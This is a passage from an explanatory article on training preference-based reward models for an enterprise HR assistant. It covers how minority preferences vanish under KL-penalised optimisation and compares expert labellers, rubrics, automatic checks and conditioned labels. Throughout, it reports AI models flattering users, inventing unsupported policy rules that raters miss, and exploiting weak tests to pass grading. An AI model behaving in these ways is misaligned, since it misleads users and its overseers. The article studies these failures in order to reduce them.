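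This limits the usual remedies. Stopping early, penalising distance from the reference model and alternating with stored pairs slow the policy's changes, but they don't correct the reward model. Cohere stopped polishing Command A when human ratings stopped improving, which guards against a score that rises while the answers become unpleasant, but not against invented rules that the raters don't notice. The developer of the HR assistant should therefore also stop training if the count of unsupported rules in held-out answers begins to rise.

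### Whose preferences count

Even a labeller who checks every fact represents only one point of view. Suppose a manager asks the assistant to draft a letter turning down an employee's request to carry over leave. The manager may prefer a firm letter that leaves out the employee's right to carry over five days. The company would want the letter to follow its policy, and the employee would want to know about the five days. An annotator who acts as the user will probably judge on the manager's behalf, and the employee has no say in the comparison.

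Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that such people can lose out. When a model encourages a user to feel blameless in a quarrel, some of the harm falls on the other person, but only the user rates the answer. Cohere's core safety rules protect third parties from serious harms such as incitement to violence. They don't cover everyday conflicts like the one over the letter, so the deploying company has to specify in its system prompt how the model should handle them, and the developer has to label preferences to match.

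Users also disagree with each other. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users. An enterprise assistant has far fewer users, but training on their combined preferences can still leave many of them unrepresented.

#### How a minority's preference disappears

Suppose 70% of labels favour a short HR answer and 30% favour a longer one that explains the rule. A reward model that learns these labels perfectly has a gap of

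$$\Delta^*=\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}=0.85$$

in favour of the short answer. The best policy multiplies the original odds by $e^{0.85/\beta}$. If the two answers start out equally likely, the result depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of short answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 4,784 | 99.98% |

At a common KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, the longer answer appears about twice in 10,000 replies, although three people in ten prefer it. Soft labels don't prevent this, because the optimisation removes the disagreement even though the reward model has captured it correctly. DPO has the same ideal solution when it trains on all the votes. IPO preserves more of the disagreement, because the opposing votes reduce its target log-probability gap to 2, which gives 88% short answers. Real training shifts replies in the same direction but doesn't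 reach these figures.

Giving long answers to a random 30% of employees would hardly be better, since many employees would get the kind they dislike. The developer needs to know who prefers which kind. Suppose that three-quarters of the labels come from long-serving staff, 90% of whom prefer short answers, and a quarter from new employees, only 10% of whom do. Overall, 70% of the labels still favour short answers. If the prompt states which group the employee belongs to, the model can learn to give short answers to long-serving staff and longer ones to new employees. Training still favours the majority preference within each group.

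#### Methods that keep disagreement

Several methods try to preserve diverse preferences, with modest results so far. Padmakumar and colleagues added a margin to their reward model, which helped most on datasets the model hadn't trained on. For prompts in those datasets with several acceptable answers, the correlation with estimated public preferences rose from 0.25 to 0.38. There were only 34 such prompts, and a language model had simulated the votes used for the margin. The researchers warn that simulated votes could misrepresent people and that their method doesn't settle how to treat minority views fairly. Even if a reward model predicts more accurately how people's preferences divide, later training can still lead a language model to choose the majority's answer every time.

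*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, mentioned in the discussion of soft labels, trains several reward functions instead of one. For any pair of answers, the share of functions that score one higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. Each function can then be used to train its own policy, so at least one policy still reflects a minority's preference. The paper reports a closer match to annotators' disagreements, but a company would still have to decide which employee gets which policy.

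Some methods with similar names address a different problem. In *DPL*, Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) use "diverse preference learning" to mean learning from differences in how strongly GPT-4 preferred one answer to another. The method learns from the quality of both answers as well as the gap between them, and treats two equally good answers as a tie. This is useful for noisy data, but it can't preserve the preferences of different groups because a single judge supplied all the scores.

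### How far the replies go

Developers have four main ways to get better judgments than a general annotator's choice between two answers, but none addresses all of these problems.

| Reply | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labellers | Wrong answers that sound right | Conflicts between groups, and flaws in a reward model trained on the labels |
| Written rubrics | Sycophancy and overlooked requirements | The choice of criteria, and mistakes by whoever applies them |
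| Automatic checks | Correctness and over-optimisation, where a program can test the answer | Tone, relevance and whose interests count |
| Labels conditioned on role or system prompt | Conflicts between users and companies, and loss of minority preferences | Correctness, and sometimes worse sycophancy |

Expert labellers need time to apply what they know. Wen and colleagues hired experienced readers and programmers, paid them more for correct judgments and let them run the code, yet they still mistook wrong answers for correct ones more often after the models were trained. An HR specialist with the policy open and no deadline would be much better at judging answers about approval rules. But the specialist works for the employer, and may not be the right person to decide what an employee would find clear or fair.

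Rubrics make the standard explicit, so people can dispute it. Huang and colleagues had a small model write its own rubrics, and based them on source documents partly to stop the model from exploiting its own grading. DPO on the resulting pairs, which needed no human labels, produced small improvements in an instruction-tuned model. Its score on explicit instructions rose from 70.3% to 72.3%, and its win rate on difficult chat prompts rose from 50.1% to 53.8%. On health questions, it gained less than a point.

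But a badly chosen criterion can do harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model judge turn values such as empathy and social harmony into rubrics, then trained a small model on them. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with rubrics that stressed these values than with versions that played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Graders using the HR rubric should therefore check whether the assistant corrected the employee's mistake before they check whether the reply was supportive.

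Automatic checks are the least susceptible to persuasive wording, but a policy can exploit a weak one. One program in Wen and colleagues' study passed every test that its human evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the full set. In the HR case, a program that looks for a citation would accept an invented rule followed by "section 4.2". Checking each claim against the cited text is much better, but it usually requires a language model, which can also make mistakes.

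Conditioning labels on the system prompt is the natural solution for an enterprise developer because it lets one model serve companies with opposite rules. It works only if the annotators see the system prompt and know whether to side with the company or the user when the user objects. Information about the user needs more care. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A note that an employee is new could help the assistant decide to explain more fully, while a profile of the employee's opinions could make it more likely to agree that all eight days carry over. The developer can test for this by asking the same questions with and without the profile and checking whether the facts in the answers change.
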